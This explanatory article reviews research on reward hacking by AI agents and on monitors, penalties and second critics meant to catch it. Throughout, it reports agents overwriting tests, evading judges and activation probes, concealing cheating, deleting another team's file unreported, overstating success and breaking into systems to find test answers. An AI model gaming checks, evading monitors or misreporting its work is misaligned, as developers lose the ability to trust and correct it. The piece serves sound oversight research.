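# Independent critics and counterfactual comparisons as checks on reward hacking by AI agents

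## Reward hacking and two ways of checking an agent's work

Reward hacking is getting a high score without accomplishing what the score is meant to measure. For example, developers might ask an AI coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run programs, to write a program. They supply a file of automated tests and count the job as done when every test passes. The agent can earn full marks by writing a program that works or by overwriting the test file so that the tests pass whatever the program does. On a hard problem, overwriting the tests is far less work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a collection of programming problems that deliberately leave this option open, to measure how often agents take it.

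Reward hacking is older than language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the research institute MIRI, describes an agent that steered a boat in circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race, and another that held a digital claw in front of a ball so that it looked to a human observer like a successful grab. To avoid relying on the score alone, developers can have something other than the agent examine the work, or they can compare what the agent did or achieved with an alternative. Either check can also fail, particularly once training rewards the agent for getting past it.

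### Policy, proxy reward and true reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In a language model, it consists of the probabilities that the network gives to each possible next piece of text, and an action may be a sentence, a command or an edit to a file.

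The score in this loop is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is how well the agent did what its developers wanted. Developers use a proxy because usually nobody can measure the true reward directly. The proxy may be the share of tests passed, a human rating, or the output of a reward model, a second neural network that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer.

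Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true reward for an output y to a prompt x as r\*(x, y) and the proxy as r̃(x, y), and call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. They attribute the gap to compression. A proxy reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. Their survey sorts hacks by what the agent exploits. The shallowest hacks exploit surface features that tend to go with good answers, such as length or a deferential tone. Deeper ones include making up reasoning that leads to a right answer and manipulating the model that judges the output. At the last level, the agent changes the tools, logs or tests through which people see its work, for example by overwriting a test file.

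This kind of failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a medical study in which a network trained on labelled chest scans to recognise pneumonia had instead learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The general rule is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

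### Why the highest score disappoints

This can happen even without any attempt to cheat. Suppose a model writes 100 outputs and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the output's true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances add, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the winning output has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55.

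To find how much of that is quality, one can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive for this kind of case. With both means at zero it reads:

expected quality, given score s = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected true quality is about 1.77, and the other 1.77 of its expected score is error. Selection creates this bias, even though each score was unbiased beforehand, because an output reaches the top of a list of 100 partly by being good and partly by being overrated. A worse measure widens the gap between score and quality. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the winner's expected score rises to 5.61 and its expected quality falls to 1.12.

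This is still a mild case, because more selection always raises expected quality. An output picked at random has an expected quality of 0, while the highest-scoring of 10,000 outputs has an expected score of 5.45 and an expected quality of 2.72. If errors were always like this, a developer could select from as many outputs as the budget allowed and halve the top score to estimate that output's quality.

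If one output in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring and scores 10 despite a true quality of 0, it wins whenever it is among the candidates.

| Outputs to choose from | Expected score, ordinary error only | Expected quality, ordinary error only | Expected quality when the exploit exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
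| 100,000 | 6.20 | 3.10 | 0.00 |

The exploit makes almost no difference at 100 outputs but completely determines the result by 100,000, so a developer who tested the score only at 100 would find nothing wrong with it.

Researchers call this procedure best-of-n selection, and it finds exploits only by chance. In training, however, once an agent finds the exploit and earns a 10, the training algorithm makes the same behaviour more likely on the next attempt. After enough repetitions, the one-in-10,000 output becomes the agent's usual output. A capable model may not need to find the exploit by chance, because it can read the scoring code and work out where the score is most wrong.

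### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this rise and fall carefully. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as the proxies. As they optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

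They described the curves with d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. For best-of-n selection the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance, so a developer who overshoots the peak by a factor of two has lost the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this form from runs with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, which makes it a real prediction and not only a fit.

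The constants α and β connect the curves to the calculation above. Ordinary independent error can make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it cannot make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute part of α to this kind of error. They attribute the fall, and so β, mainly to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, but reward models of any size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A common precaution is to penalise the policy during reinforcement learning for moving away from its starting point. In their set-up this worked no better than stopping early, though they warned that the result could depend heavily on the training settings.

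*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) bounds how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. With M comparisons behind the proxy and a permitted KL divergence of K, the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The reasoning is the same as for picking a winner from a list. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and carry no information about the rest, and the best of that many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons provide no more information to guide optimisation, and continuing risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

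Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. Log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment does not settle the exact form, but it rules out anything much faster, since growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. Under the square-root-log law, adding labels helps little, because doubling the attainable gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

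Both studies use a reward model in place of people, so neither measures the further gap between what people rate highly and what they want. Gao and colleagues also noted in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold once models could. That caveat matters more now. Rogero cites Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, in which the model's written reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes. Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which human instructions conflicted with what the grading algorithm rewarded. OpenAI's o3 strongly favored what the grader rewarded, and did so more as training went on.

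### A critic and a counterfactual comparison

A critic is any evaluator, separate from the agent, that examines the agent's work. A building inspector does the same for wiring, checking it instead of taking the electrician's word that it is safe. An AI agent's critic may be a person, a second language model or a program. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues compared human review with three other critics: a language model that judged the agent's solution, a detector for edits to the test files, and extra tests that the agent never saw. The language model was highly effective at spotting unambiguous hacks, and the hidden tests added very little. A critic that flags suspected misconduct in an agent's outputs, actions or internal activations is usually called a monitor.

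In reinforcement learning, the word "critic" also has a meaning unrelated to inspection. In actor-critic algorithms, the "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is a value estimator, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation. The algorithm compares this prediction with the reward the agent receives and adjusts the policy accordingly. The estimator learns from the proxy reward itself, so if overwriting the tests earns full marks, it will learn to predict full marks for doing so.

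Three numbers describe how well a critic, in the sense of an inspector, performs. Imagine 100 pieces of work, 20 of them faulty, and a critic that objects to 24, of which 16 are faulty. Its recall, the share of faulty work that it catches, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its objections that are correct, is 16 out of 24, or about 67%. Its false positive rate, the share of sound work that it wrongly flags, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. These figures apply only to the work on which they were measured. An agent under training may shift towards the faults that the critic misses, just as it shifts towards the errors of a reward model, and a critic whose verdict feeds into the reward is part of the proxy. The critic's reliability therefore depends heavily on its independence, the degree to which its errors, information and incentives are separate from those of the agent and of other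 critics.

A counterfactual comparison compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. Suppose a chain of shops runs a discount in December and sales rise by 30%. If sales rose by 28% in similar shops without the discount, the discount accounts for about two percentage points of the increase and Christmas for the rest. Paying the marketing manager based on total sales would therefore reward the manager for an increase that came mostly from Christmas.

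Comparisons involving AI agents may vary the agent's action, its presence, or a detail of its instructions. For example, adding a line telling a model that it is being tested can change how it behaves. METR, an independent evaluator, made a simple comparison of instructions in 2025, and Rogero reproduces the results. With its original instructions, a model hacked the task in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. The rate was 70% when the model was asked not to reward hack, and 95% when it was asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Without the original runs, a reader might attribute the 70% rate to the request not to reward hack, but the comparison suggests that the request had a small effect, or possibly none.

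Counterfactual comparisons are difficult because the alternative did not happen. METR could rerun the task with different wording, but nobody can rerun a month of a company's business without the agent. The evaluator then has to estimate what would have happened, and an agent rewarded on the comparison benefits if the estimate errs in its favor.

### Where reward hacking stands

Some of the newest models rarely hack, at least on third-party tests designed to measure it. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%. The rates for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rest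 of the range: 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse. It deleted a large file that another team still needed and finished without reporting it. With so few runs, the estimates are uncertain, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. A second round could easily reorder the models near the top, but a change of that size would not close the gap with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

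A low rate of reward hacking on one test does not mean a low rate on another. In Thaman's benchmark, the rates for 13 earlier models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. According to Rogero, METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to a test. Task difficulty seems to explain part of the variation in rates. Thaman found that models that do not hack standard tasks may start hacking again on harder versions.

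It is unclear whether more capable models hack more. Rogero cites two sets of results in which they generally do, with OpenAI's models the exception in one and Anthropic's in the other, and a third in which more capable models hacked less. It is clearer that the methods have become more elaborate. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked one route to the answers, their agents looked for ways around the block. The behaviour also occurs outside tests. The research group Transluce examined real coding sessions and found agents overstating their success and weakening the processes that review them. Nearly 2% of sessions showed flagrant or highly consequential cases.

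Hacking in training may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack sharply raised the rates of other misconduct, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked only the conversations would have thought the problem solved. The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, so that a model that hacked was still following its instructions. Nobody understands well why this helps, and later work has found gaps in the method. The Anthropic team recommends it only as one defence among several.

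## Penalising an agent for what a monitor flags during training

The most direct way to use a monitor is to run it on every attempt during training and lower the reward for each attempt it flags. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that light training against a monitor produced better-behaved agents, while heavier training taught them to hide their intent and keep hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, investigated what determines which outcome occurs.

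### Three tasks with known loopholes

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks that each contained a loophole.

- In the coding task, the model solves programming problems, and it can earn full marks by replacing the function that tests its program.
- In the medical task, it answers patients whose questions suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. It earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer, and 0.5 for being wrong in the way the patient suggested.
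- In the biography task, it earns points for detail, factual accuracy and writing quality. Detail counts double, so the model can gain by inventing facts.

In each case the model learned the hack during ordinary training, without instructions or examples that encouraged it. The researchers knew the loopholes, so they could label every answer as a hack or not and check the monitors against those labels.

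At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 prompts, and the algorithm reinforced those that scored above the average for their prompt. Training lasted 400 steps, or 200 for biographies. Wong and colleagues ran each condition ten times with different random seeds. They counted a coding run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the model gave fewer than half as many correct answers as before training. A run took 8 to 12 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip. The monitor checked 256 answers per step, or about 100,000 over a full coding run.

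One of the two monitors was a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, far larger than the agent. Its instructions explained how the task was graded and what reward hacking is in general, but didn't mention the loophole. It scored each answer from 0 to 10, and answers above a threshold were flagged.

The other was an activation probe, which examines the agent's internal state instead of its output. Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that uses the activations from one layer to estimate whether some property is present. For the coding task, Wong and colleagues trained the probe on examples of deception and related behaviour from unrelated tasks, because a developer who does not know about a loophole has no examples of its use.

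On sample coding answers collected before the monitored runs, the judge had 67% recall and a 3.5% false positive rate, while the probe had 51% recall and a 9.6% false positive rate.

### Accuracy before training and results afterwards

In the basic coding experiment, the model lost 3.0 points when it was flagged, the same amount it earned for passing the tests. All ten runs without a monitor ended in hacking, as did most runs with the judge or the probe. The judge-trained models ended up slightly better at honest coding than the original model, and the probe-trained models slightly worse. Both did much worse than models trained on the same problems without the loophole.

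The judge missed hacks slightly more often when they came with explanatory text, and such text became more common in the judged runs. But the correlations are very weak, so no single habit of this kind explains much of the judge's failure.

The researchers could separate two kinds of probe evasion by feeding the same answer to the original model and the trained one. If the probe scores the answer as innocent on the original model's activations, the agent has changed what it writes, whereas if only the trained model's activations look innocent, the agent has changed how it represents the answer internally. In all the runs with a probe penalty, the first change came before the second, which appeared only once hacking was common. The agent had no access to the probe's workings, so losing reward was enough to teach it both. The second kind is more worrying because other tools that read the model's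 activations may fail for the same reason.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work during training. When Wong and colleagues tried other judges, GLM 5.1 had nearly the same accuracy as Qwen3 235B on the sample answers (85.2% against 85.7%) and nearly the same recall. But the agent solved 19.4% of test problems honestly after training against GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though the link between capability and robustness is tentative because only four judges were tested. Reasoning before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

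### Random errors leave nothing to learn

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that no agent could learn to fool, so that they could separate the effect of a monitor's accuracy from the effect of how easily it can be fooled. They randomly flipped some of the true labels, leaving 90%, 70% or 50% correct. The simulated monitors at 70% and 90% suppressed hacking and preserved coding performance at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

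If a monitor misses one hack in ten at random, the missed hacks look just like the penalised ones, so training cannot teach the agent how to get the next hack through. A real monitor's errors, however, depend on what is in the answer. Suppose a judge catches 95% of ordinary hacks but only 20% of those written in some unusual style, and 1% of hacks start out in that style. Its measured recall is 94% at first. The unusual hacks keep their reward far more often, so training makes them more common. Once every hack has that style, recall is 20%, even though the judge has not changed.

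What the agent learns can also mislead monitors that were not used in its training. Over three runs, the judge used in training lost 43 points of accuracy. Three judges not used in training lost 34, 33 and 30 points on the same answers, so the judges evidently shared weaknesses. The confidence intervals are wide (12 to 48 points for the smallest of these losses), and stronger judges or better instructions might have kept accuracy higher. Still, a developer who added one of these three judges after training as a fresh check would have been relying on a judge much less accurate than its benchmark suggested.

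### When hacking pays

Wong and colleagues also compare the average reward for hacking with the average reward for an honest attempt. A program earns 0.5 if it compiles and another 3.0 if it passes the tests, and a flag costs 3.0. At about the time hacking took off, the model solved roughly 35% of problems honestly. If every hack compiles and passes, then

value of a hack = 3.5 − 3 × recall

value of an honest attempt = 0.5 + 3 × solve rate − 3 × false positive rate

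A monitor that is 90% accurate and makes its errors at random catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. The expected reward is then 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 for a hack and 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25 for an honest attempt, so the agent does better by being honest.

For any accuracy a, the two values are 3.5 − 3a and 1.55 − 3(1 − a). They are equal when 6a = 4.95, so the break-even accuracy is 82.5%. The results below come from the same calculation for the judge and the probe, using their recall and false positive rates from before training.

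| Monitor | Value of a hack | Value of an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Random errors, 50% accurate | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Random errors, 82.5% accurate | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Judge, before training | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, before training | 1.97 | 1.26 |

A monitor with 50% accuracy deducts an average of 1.5 points from both hacks and honest work, so hacking keeps the full advantage it had with no monitor. The judge's accuracy of 85.7% is above the break-even point, yet hacking still earns very slightly more reward than honest work. The break-even figure assumes equal error rates on hacks and honest work, but most of the judge's errors were missed hacks. For honest work to earn more, the monitor's recall minus its false positive rate must exceed one minus the solve rate, a threshold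 of 0.65 here. That difference is 0.64 for the judge and 0.41 for the probe.

At 70% accuracy, a hack earns more than twice as much as an honest attempt, so the calculation predicts hacking. This monitor did as well as the real ones, but most runs with the real monitors ended in hacking. Before training, the judge left almost no advantage to hacking, while the 70% monitor left an advantage of 0.75, so the judge should have done clearly better. The most likely reason it didn't is that the agent could learn its errors. The 90% monitor is weaker evidence for this because it also had much higher recall than either real monitor.

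Wong and colleagues describe the false positives as 10% of *correct* attempts, but their figure of 1.25 follows only if the monitor penalises 10% of all honest attempts, including the failures. If it penalised only correct attempts at that rate, an honest attempt would be worth about 1.45 and the break-even accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 74%. The 70% monitor is below both thresholds, but 82.5% is the better figure because the simulated monitors flipped labels at random and so would have penalised wrong answers too.

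The solve rate matters more. If the monitor's errors are random, the break-even accuracy is one minus half the solve rate. The model's starting solve rate on these problems averaged about 20%, which would require 90% accuracy. Even with a 90% accurate monitor, hacking earns more reward on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. On a problem it can never solve, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 0.2. The training algorithm compares answers to the same problem, so the model can learn to hack from these hard problems even when honest attempts earn more on average.

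When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, with a starting solve rate of 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that hacked fell from 100% to 60%. In the runs that did hack, hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling training to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking. On an easy problem, most honest answers already earn full marks, so a hack scores little above the average and training does little to reinforce it.

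### How strong the penalty should be

A penalty of half the passing reward is too weak to deter hacking in this task. Even if the monitor caught every hack, each would still earn 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0, against 1.55 for an honest attempt, so the agent does not need to evade the monitor to benefit from hacking. Wong and colleagues found that penalties this small did not reduce hacking at all.

When the penalty is twice the reward for passing, honesty earns the agent more than hacking with either the judge or the probe, provided they stay as accurate as they were before training. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more, but the more of the reward that comes from the monitor, the more the agent gains by avoiding its flags. To measure this, the researchers divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. A higher ratio was associated with much less hacking (a correlation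 of −0.65) and somewhat more distortion of the activations that the probe reads (a correlation of −0.24).

The worst results came from a progressive penalty, which grows with the monitor's score and so lowers the reward for almost every answer. At double weight, 40% of runs with this penalty collapsed into useless output. The model is often wrong on hard problems, so all 16 answers to a prompt may fail. If the monitor flags most of them but happens to clear one that makes no attempt at the problem, that answer gets the best score in the group. Training then makes such answers more likely, and after enough repetitions the agent stops trying to solve problems and produces whatever the monitor doesn't flag.

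A strong penalty can also damage the monitor even when the agent shows no visible misconduct. In one run, a sensitive probe flagged about 60% of answers at first. These were all false positives, because the agent never took up hacking. Over 400 steps, the agent's activations shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. The probe's recall on a stored collection of hacks fell from 89% before the run to 48% after it. A developer who looked only at the agent's answers would have seen no hacking and kept using the weakened probe.

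### Dropping flagged answers instead

A gentler option is screening, where the developer removes flagged answers from training and leaves the other scores unchanged. The agent loses nothing when the monitor flags it, so it has less pressure to evade. Screening with the probe completely prevented the shift in activations. The agent still learned to hack in ways that the probe had missed from the start, because a hack that passes screening keeps its full 3.5 points. Screening with the judge did not help.

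Even when the researchers screened with the true labels, and so removed every hack, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. They counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests, passed the replacement and failed the real tests. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training with full marks, and failed attempts at the hack stayed in too, so the agent kept learning to replace the tests. A penalty would have discouraged the hack itself, whereas screening only removed some of the examples. Screening therefore needs a monitor that also flags near misses, which means discarding more sound work.

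Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested GRAFT, a method that keeps flagged answers in training without penalising them. They add two sets of new neurons to a model. Ordinary answers update both sets, while flagged answers update only the second. The researchers delete the second set after training. The monitor never affects the reward, so the agent gains nothing by fooling it. Alongside the main task, they train the first set alone on a separate task with no loophole, so that the model works without the second set.

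They tested this on *Countdown-Code*, an arithmetic task by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) in which both the proxy reward and the true reward are easy to calculate. Their monitor could detect only one of three kinds of hack. With a reward penalty, the agent stopped using that kind but used another on about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. With GRAFT, hacking fell almost to zero once the researchers deleted the second set of neurons, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Deleting the neurons without first sorting the updates left hacking at about 22%. These reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and monitors with simple, fixed blind spots.

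### Better designs and their limits

Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced some hard prompts with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and used the probe for screening instead of penalties.

In the medical task, the improved judge cut the hacking rate by 23.2 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, with no loss of performance. This lowered the hacking rate to that of a model trained without the loophole. The improved probe cut the rate by 22.4 points, with a performance loss of 1.2 points. It used a threshold that had wrongly flagged 48% of sound answers in earlier tests, so training discarded many sound answers.

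The biography results were more uneven. The basic judge had not reduced hacking at all, while the improved judge cut it by 86.2 points and suppressed it fully. The improved probe cut it by only about 9 points. Its recall was 68% on sample answers, but it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training. Suppressing the hack only partly restored the share of claims that the grader could confirm. That share was 11% in biographies from unmonitored models, 32% with the improved judge, and 49% when the model trained without the loophole.

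These fairly simple changes produced large improvements, but all the results come from one small model, Qwen3-4B, which did not reason in writing before it answered. A larger model might find subtler hacks that the same monitor might miss. The researchers also knew each loophole in advance. They did not reveal it in the judge's instructions, but they set the judge's threshold using labelled examples from the same task, which a developer facing an unknown hack would not have. They conclude that no method fully stopped hacking without hurting performance, though the medical judge comes close.

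### Whether a better monitor removes the incentive

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that better monitors do not solve the underlying problem. An agent might earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more on average, training teaches the agent to treat the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what its developers want. More training can also make the agent better at evasion, and therefore less safe. Improving the monitor helps, but a sufficiently dangerous agent may need to evade it only once. An earlier essay, *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming*, makes the related point that a penalty for lying looks the same to the agent as a penalty for getting caught lying.

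The break-even calculation shows that Baum's premise held for the judge and the probe in the coding task even before the agent had learned to evade them. It did not hold on average for the 90% monitor with random errors, so a good enough monitor can remove the average incentive to hack if it stays that good. Real monitors got worse as the agent learned to evade them. If the judge's recall fell from 67% to 40%, the value of a hack would rise from 1.48 to 2.30 while honest work stayed at 1.45. Baum's argument is therefore strongest against monitors that stay fixed while the agent changes, and weaker against critics that developers retrain along the way.

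A better monitor also leaves the incentive in place on tasks that the agent cannot do honestly. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, studies this with a mathematical model in which an agent can work honestly, cheat openly or cheat in a concealed way. A detected cheat forfeits its reward. Concealed cheating beats open cheating when it lowers the chance of detection by more than the effort of concealment costs, with both measured in units of the reward. On tasks that the agent is confident it can solve, the penalty restores honest work. On impossible tasks, concealed cheating stops paying only if

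chance of detecting it > 1 − cost of concealing − cost of cheating

That requires near-certain detection when both costs are small. In Hochberg's illustrative example, the agent conceals its cheating whenever it thinks a task has more than an 8% chance of being impossible.

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows that even rare audits can deter misconduct if the penalty is much larger than the gain. Gans and Holden point out that fines for people are limited by what they own, whereas an AI developer sets the agent's rewards and can make the penalty that large. Their result requires that evidence of misconduct survive attempts at concealment and that the agent be unable to learn in advance when an audit will come. It limits Baum's argument, since the incentive can disappear even without frequent monitoring. But the judge and the probe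 do not meet the first condition, because the agent learned to produce hacks that they did not detect. A larger penalty also falls on sound work that the monitor wrongly flags. In Hochberg's model, it helps only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work, and in his example the penalty must be more than 8.7 times the reward.

There is also evidence that stronger penalties can reduce cheating and not merely hide it. Hochberg reanalysed 266 training runs that Taufeeque and colleagues had released with *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of coding models trained with penalties from deception probes. With no penalty, 72% of runs produced a model whose pass rate was more than 30 percentage points higher on the visible test than on the full set, which is a sign of cheating. That share fell to 53%, 34% and 14% as the penalty rose. Low probe scores, however, were weak evidence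 of honesty. Of the 67 runs that scored low on both the trained and the original model's activations, 33 still had a gap of more than 10 points. Including a monitor in the reward can therefore work better than Baum's argument suggests, but a developer needs evidence other than the monitor's score to know whether it has.

Baum also claims that training can encourage motivated reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning. In motivated reasoning, a model starts from the conclusion that earns reward and finds reasons for it. Wong and colleagues could not test this claim because their agent did not write out its reasoning. Howe and Carroll (2025) offer some support for it in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained models on rewards that conflicted with a written set of principles, and had another language model judge whether the models' reasoning was genuine. Motivated reasoning increased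 during training on every task.

If penalising what the monitor flags teaches an agent to conceal its hacks, a developer can keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward. According to Hochberg, OpenAI does this with the monitors it uses to detect misalignment, leaving flagged samples in training with their rewards unchanged. This avoids training the agent to evade the monitor, but the hack still earns as much reward as before. Hochberg recommends repairing the task so that cheating earns no reward whether or not anyone detects it, which removes any reason to conceal it. In the coding task, that would mean preventing the agent from replacing the tests. However, developers can repair only the flaws they know about, and they often rely on monitors to find them.

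Another option is to reward the agent for correctly reporting that it cannot complete a task, so that it can earn something without cheating. The developer must then check a sample of the reports, or the agent can collect the reward by calling solvable tasks impossible. In Hochberg's simulations of a single network trained on both solvable and impossible tasks, the network was often still concealing its cheating at the end of training if the reward for reports was added at the same time as the penalty. Rewarding honest reports from the beginning of training prevented this in nearly all runs.

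## When a second reviewer catches what the first one misses

A developer who doesn't want to depend on one monitor's score can add a second critic. The second critic helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses, which depends on how independent the two critics are of each other and of the agent.

### Information, errors and incentives

A critic works from separate information if it does not see the conversation in which the agent produced the work. When a model reviews its own code in the same session, its context still contains its earlier reasoning, including whatever led to any mistakes. Pasting only the code into a fresh session removes that influence and takes almost no effort.

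A critic has separate errors if it tends to make mistakes in different cases from the agent. A fresh session does not ensure this, because a model that wrongly treats a library function's output as sorted will probably do so again in the next session. The usual remedy is to use a different model. A reviewer that shares a model with the coder, as OpenAI's does, may have separate information but still make the same errors.

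A critic has separate incentives from the agent if it isn't rewarded for the agent's success. Even a skilled building inspector has a reason to pass bad houses if their bonus depends on how many pass. Likewise, a critic model that earns reward whenever the agent does has an incentive to approve bad work.

### What a second critic adds

In the earlier example, a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 outputs, and the critic's errors vary as much as the outputs' true quality. The winner's expected quality is 1.77, while a perfect critic would bring it to 2.51. Now suppose the developer adds a second, equally accurate critic and selects on the average of the two scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the error that remains when J critics each have error variance σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

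variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the two critics' errors are independent, their average error has a variance of 0.5. The average scores then have a variance of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.22, or 3.07. Quality makes up two thirds of that, or about 2.05. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average error is 0.8 and the expected quality is only 1.87. The correlation removes about two thirds of the benefit of adding the second critic.

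| Critics | Correlation of errors | Variance of average error | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.87 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.11 | 2.38 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.98 |

When critics have a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of them does worse than two independent critics. The effective number of critics is the number of independent critics that would do as well as the panel. For J critics with correlation ρ, it is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). Two critics with a correlation of 0.6 count as 1.25, and no panel with that correlation can count as more than 1.67.

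Real panels have this problem too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

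### Faults that no critic catches

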